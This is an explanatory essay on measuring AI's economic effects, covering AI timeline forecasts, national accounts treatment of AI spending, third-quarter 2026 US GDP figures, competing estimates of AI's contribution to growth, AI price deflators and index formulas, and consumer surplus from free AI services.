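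The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, revised its predictions five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments choose to slow progress substantially. They define it roughly as an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the revision, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave even odds of such a system before 2029.

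The revision depends heavily on METR's estimate. If AI has sped up progress by 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025. They released the update quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

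Their forecasts had barely moved three months earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the method they preferred at that time, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the remainder doubles every six months, the speed-up reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. Any error in the measured speed-up therefore affects the forecast, and METR's studies of developers have shown how large those errors can be.

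The group's record gives some reason for caution about the new date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. In July 2026, after more data had come in, their preliminary analysis raised the figure to about 75%. Both figures predate METR's assessment.

An AI system that could do AI research would automate a tiny part of the economy. Its effects on other work would depend on broad capabilities and adoption, so its arrival in 2027 would not by itself produce explosive GDP growth in 2028. Suppose AI were four years from being able to do a certain job, and firms would then need another ten years to reorganise around it. Doubling the pace of AI progress would halve the first period to two years but leave the second unchanged, so the full gain in output would arrive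 after 12 years instead of 14.

AI could also shorten the second period, for instance by redesigning a firm's software or training its staff. It would be less able to shorten the time it takes to build factories, change regulations or win customers' trust.

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches its singularity much earlier, by the end of 2033, if AI takes over all software research at the end of 2027 and is already doing 5% of tasks elsewhere. In Jones and Tonetti's slow path, growth per person rises only to 2.5% by 2075. Faster AI research brings the economy closer to the 2033 date only if AI also takes over the weak links outside research, and METR's assessment did not measure how fast that is happening.

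## Where AI appears in the national accounts

Better AI raises measured GDP only through transactions that statisticians record. Large technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but how much of this counts as American output depends on what they buy, where it comes from and who uses it. Statisticians add up spending by final buyers and subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

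The GDP formula subtracts imports because consumption and investment include goods made abroad, which are not part of the country's output. Importing more therefore does not by itself make GDP smaller.

### Following a dollar through the accounts

If an American cloud company spends a dollar on AI chips made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by a dollar, so GDP does not change. The same is true if the company stores the chips in a warehouse, because additions to inventories also count as investment. But if an American company such as Nvidia designed the chips, and 60 cents of the price pays for design work in California, American output is 60 cents higher, and statisticians should record that amount as an export of services. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, warn that the official figures may miss some of this income.

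A larger share of the spending on a data centre is domestic. The same three economists, who work at the Bank of Italy, estimate that installing a modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including land, buildings, power and cooling. About two-thirds of that is for the rack itself. If the rack is imported and everything else is American, a dollar spent on the data centre adds about 33 cents to GDP. It adds less if some of the cooling equipment is also imported, and money spent on land adds nothing because land isn't produced.

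When a household pays a dollar for a chatbot subscription, consumption rises by a dollar. If the model runs in an American data centre on American electricity, GDP also rises by a dollar. But if the household cancels a streaming service to pay for the chatbot, total consumption doesn't change.

When a firm buys an AI subscription for its staff, the spending is an intermediate purchase, so GDP rises only if the firm produces more, as when a tax adviser takes on a second client. Most models of AI and growth are about this kind of use, which has no separate line in the national accounts.

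Training a model can count as investment, because the national accounts treat research and development as an asset that lasts for years. If OpenAI rents Amazon's cloud to train a model and books the cost as research, investment rises by the amount it spends. If it rents the same chips to answer a business customer's questions, the cost counts as intermediate consumption. Statisticians value a company's in-house research at cost, so a billion-dollar training run adds a billion dollars to nominal investment whether the new model has twice the old one's time horizon or the same one.

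Free AI services add almost nothing to GDP, however much people value them, because households pay nothing and the computing is an intermediate cost for the AI company. If advertisers pay for the service, their spending is intermediate too.

| A dollar spent on | Entry in the accounts | Direct effect on American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A chip made abroad | Investment +$1, imports −$1 | None |
| A data centre with foreign servers | Investment +$1, imports −$0.67 | +$0.33 |
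| A household's subscription | Consumption +$1 | +$1 |
| A firm's AI access | Intermediate purchase | None until the firm's output changes |
| A foreign firm's use of an American data centre | Exports +$1 | +$1 |
| Computing to train a model in an American data centre | Investment +$1 | +$1 |
| Computing for free users | Intermediate purchase | None |

Spending raises GDP growth only while it is increasing. A company that spends $100 billion a year on construction keeps GDP $100 billion higher than it would otherwise be, but adds nothing to growth after the first year. The finished data centres can then add to GDP through sales of AI services. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, the $4.5 million rack rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year at published prices and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. They conclude that sales of AI services could soon add about as much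 to GDP as the investment has.

That conclusion assumes that the racks are always busy, that customers pay close to the published prices, and that most of the services go to final buyers. Nobody has data on the last point. If firms buy half the services for their own use, the direct addition to GDP is half as large.

GDP also doesn't subtract the cost of equipment wearing out. If the server rack costs $3 million and lasts four years, its owner needs $750,000 a year to replace it. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore expect data centres to raise GDP much more than net income, which subtracts such costs.

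### The American figures for the third quarter of 2026

On 25 November, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, sharply raised its estimate of third-quarter growth. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts real GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 3.4% in the advance estimate a month earlier. The annual rate in the second quarter was 2.2%. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. GDP grew by 1.1% in the third quarter itself.

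| Growth in the third quarter, annual rate | Advance estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Nominal GDP | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Real consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Real business investment | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Real investment in equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |

The categories closest to AI grew quickly. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the advance estimate, investment in computers and related equipment rose at a 37.4% rate and investment in software at a 9.6% rate. In the second estimate, investment in intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose at a 13.6% rate, according to the Chinese financial news report *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (Eastmoney, 2026). Software accounted for about 65% of that increase.

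IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because BEA received new producer-price data for its software deflator. BEA raised its estimate of real GDP growth by 0.9 percentage points but its estimate of nominal growth by only 0.6. About a third of the revision to real growth therefore came from lower estimated inflation rather than higher estimated spending.

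Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that computer prices rose at a 13.1% annual rate after falling for decades, as demand for AI chips exceeded supply. Together with the 37.4% real increase in spending, this means companies' nominal spending on computers grew at a rate of about 55%.

Much of the equipment came from abroad. Baker reports that real imports grew at a 19.7% rate in the advance estimate, and according to Eastmoney they subtracted about 2.6 percentage points from growth in the second estimate. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, cites analysts who attribute about 1.5 points of this to semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment. These goods made up 28% of imports, but if the 1.5 and 2.6 point figures are both right, they account for nearly 60% of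 the subtraction. Some buyers were also buying early to avoid a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, due to start on 4 December.

*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), an Econbrowser post by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that in the second estimate, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero. The comparison leaves out data centre construction, but Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), also on Econbrowser, finds that including it for the years up to 2025 would not change the overall picture.

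### Why estimates of AI's part in growth differ so much

Published estimates of AI's contribution to American growth range from below zero to nearly all of it, partly because economists count different entries in the national accounts for the same purchases. In the 2025 data that Carpinelli and colleagues use, for example, investment in information processing equipment and software grew at annual rates of 36% and 20% in the first two quarters. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that these two categories accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in that half-year.

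Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports of technology goods from the same investment. This reduced its contribution to growth in the first quarter from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. Net of imports, the contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They also tried a production-side method, which adds up the growth in value added at computer manufacturers, data-processing firms and computer-services firms. This gives 0.5 points for the first quarter and 0.7 for the second.

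| Method | What it counts | Share of growth, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, Furman's calculation | All investment in information processing equipment and software | 92% |
| Gross, by the research firm Evercore ISI | Investment driven by AI | 70% |
| Net of imports | Investment in equipment and software, minus technology imports | 28% (calculated from the quarterly figures) |
| Value added | Output of technology industries | about 40% |

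The value-added method includes services sold from existing data centres, which investment figures miss. It also includes much computing work unrelated to AI.

Each method has its own errors. Baker notes that Americans stocked up on foreign goods in early 2025 before new tariffs, and computer imports rose at a 236% annual rate in the first quarter. Imported servers that went into warehouses count as inventories, not technology investment. Subtracting those imports from technology investment therefore makes the net contribution too small in that quarter and too large when companies later install the servers.

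Shares of growth are also unstable because total growth is small and BEA revises it. The 28% share is based on the growth rates published at the time, −0.6% and 3.8%. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives the revised rates as 0.1% and 4%. If technology's contribution is unchanged, its share falls from 28% to 22%. It is therefore better to compare contributions in percentage points than as shares of growth.

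The estimates for 2026 are just as far apart. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The analysts in Kommersant estimate that AI equipment subtracts 1.5 points. If Slok's number is for investment before imports are subtracted, as its size suggests, the two estimates cover much the same equipment, counted as investment in one and as imports in the other, and their sum is close to Chinn's figure of zero. Kommersant's conclusion that AI holds back American growth leaves out the investment that the imports offset.

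None of these sums shows how large the economy would be without the AI boom. To estimate this, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) runs the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy with and without the construction of data centres. Furman, who reached the 92% figure by another method, finds that building them has raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment comes from abroad. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, doubles the effect to 0.6%.

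When the economy is already near full employment, extra demand from AI companies raises interest rates and draws resources away from other uses. The model allows for this effect, which the accounting methods leave out. Baker points out that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that some businesses cannot find construction workers. Without the AI boom, some construction workers would have built houses instead.

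The effect through share prices could be larger than Furman's simulation implies. Chinn cites a study by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to gains in stock market wealth. Not all of those gains came from AI, though, and they would disappear if investors changed their minds about it.

Whether to use gross or net figures depends on whose output is being measured. A chip made in Taiwan is part of world output even though it adds nothing to American GDP. For a model of the whole world economy, such as GATE, the gross figure is closer to correct.

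### The attempt to count AI production

All of these estimates measure technology in general, because no official category covers AI alone. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026), BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak propose a satellite account for AI, a supplementary set of statistics for an activity that cuts across the usual industries. BEA already has such accounts for the marine economy (1.8% of GDP in 2022) and the digital economy (10%).

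To build a satellite account, statisticians choose the relevant products from BEA's supply and use tables, which record what every industry makes and who buys it. They then estimate how much of each product belongs to the activity being measured, and calculate the value added and employment from producing that share. For AI, the products would be chips, software, computer and data services, and research.

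Highfill and colleagues do not give a dollar figure for AI. The tables contain thousands of products, but none that consists only of AI. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. A 2019 government survey found 2,590 companies doing AI research, but later surveys have not covered it consistently. Statisticians could fill some gaps with company accounts, such as Nvidia's, or with private vendors' data, which is often expensive. New government surveys would take many years.

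They would also have to decide what to include. Counting data centre construction would increase AI's measured share of GDP without any change in the economy. Even a complete list of sales would not be enough to calculate real growth, because no official price index covers AI products specifically. Highfill and colleagues warn that the choice of price index could substantially affect the results, especially for chips and servers.

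A satellite account would measure the production of AI, not its effect on other industries. If an insurance company uses AI to handle twice as many claims, the account would include what the company paid for the AI, but the additional claims would count toward the insurance industry's output. Economists look at productivity to find AI's effect on other industries.

### Whether AI is in the productivity data

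In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. They date most of the recent rise in productivity growth to before the current AI systems and think it likely reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They attribute the small effect partly to most firms using AI lightly or not at all.

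The staff do find AI elsewhere in the economy. Companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Demand from data centres has raised memory chip prices, and software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. These increases have been large enough to raise headline inflation. Carollo and colleagues also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity later.

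Furman is somewhat more positive about the present. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little and says that "if you squint, you can see signs of it", but he calls the signs debatable and leaves them out of his 0.3%. Both positions are compatible with AI adding a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, but not several points.

The dates are good evidence that generative AI did not start the rise in productivity growth, but weaker evidence about what has kept it going. If the original cause had faded while AI's effect grew, total productivity growth could have stayed the same. Checking whether this happened would require data on whether productivity rose most in the firms and industries that use AI most. Most of the staff's analysis also dates from June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

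Data from that quarter are not enough to show whether AI is raising productivity. Baker expected productivity growth of slightly over 2% based on the advance estimate, below the rates of the 1990s technology boom. If hours worked are unchanged, the later revision to GDP would raise this to about 3%. An increase of that size would normally be seen as a possible effect of AI, but part of it comes from BEA's new price data for software.

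### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can also lag because firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and clean up their data before they benefit from a new technology. This work has lasting value, but the accounts include little of it as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and later rises above its starting level.

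Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, three of them stop producing and work out how to use AI. They then return to their jobs, and the new methods raise everyone's output by 2%.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including reorganisation | Measured growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 3 | 97 | 100 | −3% | 0% |
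| 2 | 3 | 97 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 102 | 102 | 5.2% | 2% |
| 4 | 0 | 102 | 102 | 0% | 0% |

Measured productivity falls in the first year, although people work as hard and create as much as before. In the third year, measured growth is 5.2%, but more than half of that is just the three workers returning to their old jobs. In a real economy, where other things keep improving, the dip would probably appear as slower growth instead of a fall.

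Hidden investment distorts TFP in two opposite ways. Statisticians leave the investment out of output, which makes TFP growth look too low. They also leave the resulting capital out of inputs, so when new methods raise output, they attribute the gain to TFP. Approximately,

error in TFP growth = (hidden capital's share of income × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)

Early on, hidden investment grows quickly from a small base, and omitting it lowers measured TFP growth by more than omitting hidden capital raises it. For example, if hidden investment is 1% of output and grows by 50% a year, omitting it lowers measured growth by 0.5 points. If hidden capital earns 0.5% of income and grows by 40% a year, omitting it adds 0.2 points, so measured TFP growth is 0.3 points too low. Years later, the investment might be 2% of output and grow by 5% a year, while the capital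 earns 3% of income and grows by 10%. Measured TFP growth is then 0.2 points too high.

The effect can be large over time. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would raise the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 to about 16% above the official figure. The same could be happening with AI, which would reconcile rapid adoption in some firms with the small effects that Carollo and colleagues find.

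Weak productivity figures are consistent with both the J-curve and the simpler view that AI has not yet had much effect. The size of the unmeasured investment helps to distinguish the two. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth every year, firms would have to increase this investment by about 1% of GDP each year. After four years it would reach 4% of GDP, as much as Carpinelli and colleagues report for all measured investment in information processing equipment and software. This is possible in principle, since reorganising around computers often cost firms more than the computers did. But it is hard to believe when most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the J-curve more plausibly explains a shortfall of a few tenths of a point in annual growth than the absence of a boom.

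## Adjusting AI output for price and quality

Official statistics could also understate AI output because AI prices are falling quickly. If firms double their spending on AI while the price of a given amount of AI falls by 90%, real AI output rises 20-fold. Statisticians will record that full rise only if their deflator includes the whole price fall, and they have no deflator for AI alone. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, built one and used it to calculate the output of the American AI industry as if it were a separate country.

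### From electricity to "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey start their estimate with electricity, because a given type of AI chip uses a fairly predictable amount of it. They combine projections of data centres' electricity use with each chip type's power needs and share of the installed stock to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the rent for each type. In round figures, a chip might use one kilowatt, including cooling, and rent for $2 an hour. A data centre that consumes a billion kilowatt-hours has then run its chips for a billion hours in total, which is $2 billion of computing whether the owner rents the chips out or uses them itself.

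By this method, American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing capacity grew even faster, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more calculations per dollar. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending from worldwide chip sales. They found the two methods broadly consistent after allowing for geography, but worldwide spending grew much faster in 2024, by 291% compared with 145% in the United States.

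The next step is to divide the computing between inference (running finished models to answer requests) and training, including research. AI companies publish very little about this split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume it is even, based on anecdotal accounts.

To get from computing to "AI GDP", they imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. They count training as investment, and value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the inference computing, a markup based on AI companies' profit margins. New chips cancel out, since the island imports them and installs them as investment. For 2025 the sum is

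training ($110 billion) + AI services ($164 billion) − electricity ($12 billion) − labour ($11 billion) = $251 billion

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025. The dollar total depends little on the assumption that inference uses half of the computing. If the share were 30% or 70%, the total would be $233 billion or $268 billion (calculated here from the published components).

To adjust for quality, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of inference at a given level of performance falls by 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. With spending up 2.4-fold, real inference output grew about 39-fold. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year, which gives real growth of about ninefold. Real AI GDP as a whole grew about 27-fold a year. At that rate, AI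 GDP of $42 billion in 2023 becomes $31 trillion two years later in 2023 prices, slightly more than the American economy produces in a year.

The calculation combines the cost of producing AI with the price customers pay for it, so it assumes profit margins stayed about the same. If AI companies cut prices by accepting lower margins, the estimate would count part of the price cut as extra output.

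### How fast AI gets cheaper

The 94% comes from prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among many companies' models. Korinek and McKelvey group the models into performance tiers and follow the price per token (a word or part of a word) of the cheapest model in each tier. A new tier enters the index the month after it first appears. The price per token fell by 97% a year, or 35-fold. But models' answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer fell by only 94% a year, or 16-fold.

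*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a similar rate from a different measurement. It summarises an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 92% a year, or 13-fold. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

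Epoch AI measures the cost per question directly, so it needs no separate correction for longer answers. Its result also depends on the subjects tested, with costs falling 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. The rate varies even more with how long ago models first reached a given score, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An index that keeps adding new tiers, as Korinek and McKelvey's does, therefore includes more of the steepest falls. The decline is also uneven over time. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

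*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. It compares two methods that statistical agencies use. A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality, and then how much the price of a given level of quality has changed. The two indexes differ greatly for AI because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price instead, and a matched-model index misses that improvement.

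Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model prices fell by 7% a year and hedonic prices by about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). Half of the hedonic fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026.

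| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey, per token | Performance tier, cheapest model | 97% |
| Korinek and McKelvey, allowing for longer answers | Performance tier, cheapest model | 94% |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, cheapest way to reach it | 92% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Capability, all models on sale | 40% |
| Zhu, matched-model | The model itself | 7% |

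*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also holds benchmark performance fixed and finds that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, or 80% to 90%. The main divide is thus between studies that follow the cheapest model and Zhu's, which weights every listing equally, including old models that few people still buy. This explains only part of the gap, because even in Zhu's data the price of the cheapest model with above-median capability fell by only 37% a year. The period may also matter, since Zhu's main estimate covers only January 2025 to July 2026, while Epoch AI's goes back to 2023.

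A deflator for GDP should follow what customers buy, and *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, suggests that many do not switch to the cheapest model. Models priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and expensive models remain popular for important work. The study compares different models, so it does not show how customers respond when one model's price falls, but it does suggest that indices based on the cheapest model exaggerate the fall in what people pay. In Zhu's one test with usage data, however, weighting by use increased the yearly price fall from 86% to 95% among 56 models sold on OpenRouter in 2025. With so few models and wide intervals, neither result establishes which rate is right for AI as a whole.

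### Why the index formula matters

Even with an agreed deflator, AI's contribution to GDP growth depends on which year's prices statisticians use to value the extra output. Korinek and McKelvey estimate nominal AI GDP at about 0.35% of American GDP in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, with real AI output growing 27.6-fold between the two years. At 2024 prices, AI output rises from $102 billion to $2.8 trillion, which adds about $2.7 trillion to the economy. At 2025 prices, it rises from $9 billion to $251 billion, which adds $242 billion.

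As contributions to GDP growth, with G for the growth factor of AI output, these are approximately

first-year weights: share in 2024 × (G − 1) = 0.35% × 26.6 = 9.3 points

last-year weights: share in 2025 × (1 − 1/G) = 0.8% × 0.96 = 0.8 points

BEA uses the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the two growth factors: √(1.093 × 1.008) = 1.050, or 5.0 points. The table repeats the calculation with other deflators, applied to all of AI GDP. All contributions are the author's calculations, in percentage points of 2025 GDP growth, with the rest of the economy held constant.

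| Deflator | Growth factor of real AI output | First-year weights | Last-year weights | Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zhu, hedonic | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 27.6 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Roodman and Bye | 32 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

The choice of deflator hardly matters with last-year weights, but it matters a great deal with first-year weights, which value every unit of AI at the price people paid before it became cheap. The 9.3-point figure is too high because most of the buyers who arrived in 2025 would not have paid 2024 prices, and the 0.8-point figure is too low because many of them would have paid more than the 2025 price.

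The Fisher index is normally a good compromise because prices change little from one year to the next, so the two sets of weights nearly agree. Here the weights differ by a factor of 12, which makes the compromise arbitrary. Applying the Fisher formula quarter by quarter, assuming steady growth during the year, gives about 2 points instead of 5. The Törnqvist index, which economists usually treat as interchangeable with the Fisher index, gives 1.9 points. It multiplies AI's average share over the two years by AI's growth in log points.

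Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality improvements in AI could have added at most 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The annual Fisher calculation gives 2.1 and 5.0 points for the same years. About 0.2 and 0.5 points of these totals would remain without any quality adjustment, so the adjustment itself adds 1.9 and 4.5 points, close to their figures.

They call it an upper bound because firms buy much of this AI as an intermediate input. If statisticians adopted an AI deflator that fell faster, they would record more real output at the AI company but also more real inputs at its customer, and the two increases would cancel out in GDP. For example, a tax adviser who uses AI to prepare returns would appear to be using 27 times as much AI to produce the same returns.

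Training doesn't cancel out this way, because it counts as investment. It makes up about 44% of AI GDP, and its real output grew about ninefold in 2025. Training alone would add about 0.8 percentage points to 2025 growth under the annual Fisher method. Sales to households and foreign customers would add more, but nobody knows how large they are.

### Whether a better score is worth more

Korinek and McKelvey's deflator treats a dollar of AI in 2025 as equal to $16 of AI a year earlier. This is a real saving for a customer who only needs last year's performance. But most of the spending goes on better models, and a better answer is not the same as 16 copies of a worse one. Conversable Economist (2026) points out that such quality adjustments measure what producers make but don't directly measure how much buyers value it. Extra capability may be worth a lot up to some point and little after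 that, in which case the deflator could overstate its value. The deflator could also understate it, since a model that can do a job no earlier model could do may be worth more than any number of its predecessors.

Market prices give some indication of what buyers will pay for capability. In Zhu's main estimate, a model one standard deviation higher on the capability scale costs about 75% more. The average model on sale improved by about one standard deviation a year, so at those prices it was worth about 1.8 times as much as the year before, far below 16. But competition may keep the premium below what customers would pay, so a year's progress could be worth more than this estimate.

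Trials and tests of real work also suggest a smaller gain. In Merali's trial, each year of model progress cut office professionals' time per task by only 8%. The two models that lead Epoch AI's capability index fall short of its standard for employees. Such tests do not measure the value of a cheaper answer, but they show that a large benchmark gain can come with a modest gain in finished work.

The benchmarks may be unreliable. Zhu examined nine of the ten tests that link older and newer models on the capability scale, and six behaved differently for models released in different years. One possible cause is contamination, where a model has seen the questions during training. Removing the six tests left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the measured distances between them. As a result, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 53% to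 30% under one standard correction for measurement error.

Customers care most about the price of a completed task, which also depends on how much text a model generates. Zhu found no clear decline in that price after adjusting for quality. The data were too weak to rule out a decline, because they included only one measurement of token use per model and covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Statisticians could collect better data by recording token use every month, as Zhu recommends. To measure economic value, they would also need to record whether the customer could use the result.

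### The earlier debate about digital goods

Economists have long suspected that GDP misses the value of digital technology. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by Jerry Hausman, which found that the American consumer price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phones. Official deflators for semiconductors also understated price falls for years. Manufacturers kept the posted prices of existing chips steady and offered better value in new ones, as AI developers do.

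When productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, some economists suggested that the statistics were missing the benefits of the internet. David Byrne and colleagues in 2016 and Chad Syverson in 2017 concluded that the missing value was real but too small to explain the slowdown. The pattern of slowdowns across countries also did not match what mismeasurement would produce. Mismeasurement can make growth appear to slow only if the error gets bigger. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, measured growth is always half a point too low, but it does not slow as a result.

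Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion and do not claim that mismeasured AI is already large enough to change headline GDP much. The table supports them if Zhu's deflators are about right. Replacing matched-model prices with hedonic ones raises AI's contribution to 2025 growth by about 0.3 percentage points, before subtracting the AI that firms use as an input.

They expect future AI to differ from earlier digital technology, which complemented human work. Better chips made workers more productive, and free websites were useful only to people with time to visit them, so human time limited the gains. AI could replace the labour itself, and its price should then be compared with human wages as well as with the price of last year's AI. If a freelancer charges $200 for a job and AI does it for $50, the customer saves $150. A further 16-fold fall in AI's price saves only about another $47.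 The largest gain comes when AI first becomes good enough to replace the freelancer, and a deflator that compares AI models only with each other misses that gain.

This is a good reason to expect larger effects on output, but a weaker reason to expect larger measurement errors. When AI does the work of an accountant or a builder, statisticians already count the tax returns and houses it helps produce, since these are ordinary products with prices. They would miss AI's contribution mainly where it improves quality in ways that are hard to measure, as in medical advice or teaching.

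### Free AI and consumer surplus

GDP also leaves out most of the benefit people get from free AI. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they do pay. If someone would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20, consumption in GDP rises by $20 and the other $10 is surplus. If the chatbot is free, the whole $30 is surplus and consumption does not rise. GDP excludes this surplus by design because it measures production at market prices, not well-being.

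Researchers estimate the surplus from free services by offering people money to give them up. Imagine that 100 users are offered money to stop using a chatbot for a month. Fifty would accept $10 or less, another 30 would want between $10 and $30, and the last 20 would want between $30 and $100. If valuations are spread evenly within each group, the chatbot is worth $2,150 a month to the 100 users, or $21.50 each. The results are more reliable if researchers pay some participants and check that they stop using the service, because people answering a hypothetical question have little reason to be accurate.

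Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed GDP-B, which adds the value of new and free goods to conventional GDP. The effect on growth depends on how much the surplus from these goods increases each year. If the chatbot in the example gained 50 million American users in a year, the surplus would grow by about $13 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Adding a percentage point to growth would require about $300 billion of new surplus every year, equivalent to 250 million people each gaining another $100 a month. Free AI may therefore be very valuable to its users while adding only a few hundredths or tenths of a percentage point to annual growth.

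These estimates depend on the alternatives people have. Someone may ask for little to give up one chatbot if another is just as good, but far more to give up all of them, so adding up separate surveys of each chatbot would understate their total value. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. And if they use a free chatbot at work, part of its value may already be in GDP through their employer's output.

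Korinek and McKelvey's production-based estimate avoids part of the problem, because free users' requests use chips and electricity just as paid ones do. But it values those requests at the cost of the computing, which can be far from what they are worth to users. A student who replaces a $40 tutoring session with a free chatbot lowers GDP by $40 and adds perhaps a few cents to AI GDP, even if the chatbot teaches just as well.

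## How AI can stay a small share of GDP while growth speeds up

AI's share of nominal GDP doesn't depend on the choice of deflator, because it compares two sums of money at current prices. If AI gets cheaper as fast as people use more of it, real AI output can grow rapidly while the share stays the same. The American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, which Korinek and McKelvey compare with the revenues of American passenger airlines. An industry of that size could contribute a little or a lot to growth, depending on how its customers use its products.

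### Share, contribution and effect

People debating AI and growth often mix up three numbers. AI's share of nominal GDP is the value added in producing AI, divided by GDP. Its contribution to growth is that share multiplied by the growth rate of real AI output. Its effect on the rest of the economy is how much it changes growth in everything else, which has no entry in the national accounts.

Suppose AI is 1% of GDP, real AI output grows by 50% in a year, and AI helps the rest of the economy grow by 4% instead of 2%. AI's own output adds 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth, and its effect on the rest of the economy adds about 2 more. If AI's price falls by about 30% in the same year and other prices rise by 2%, AI is still about 1% of GDP at the end of the year.

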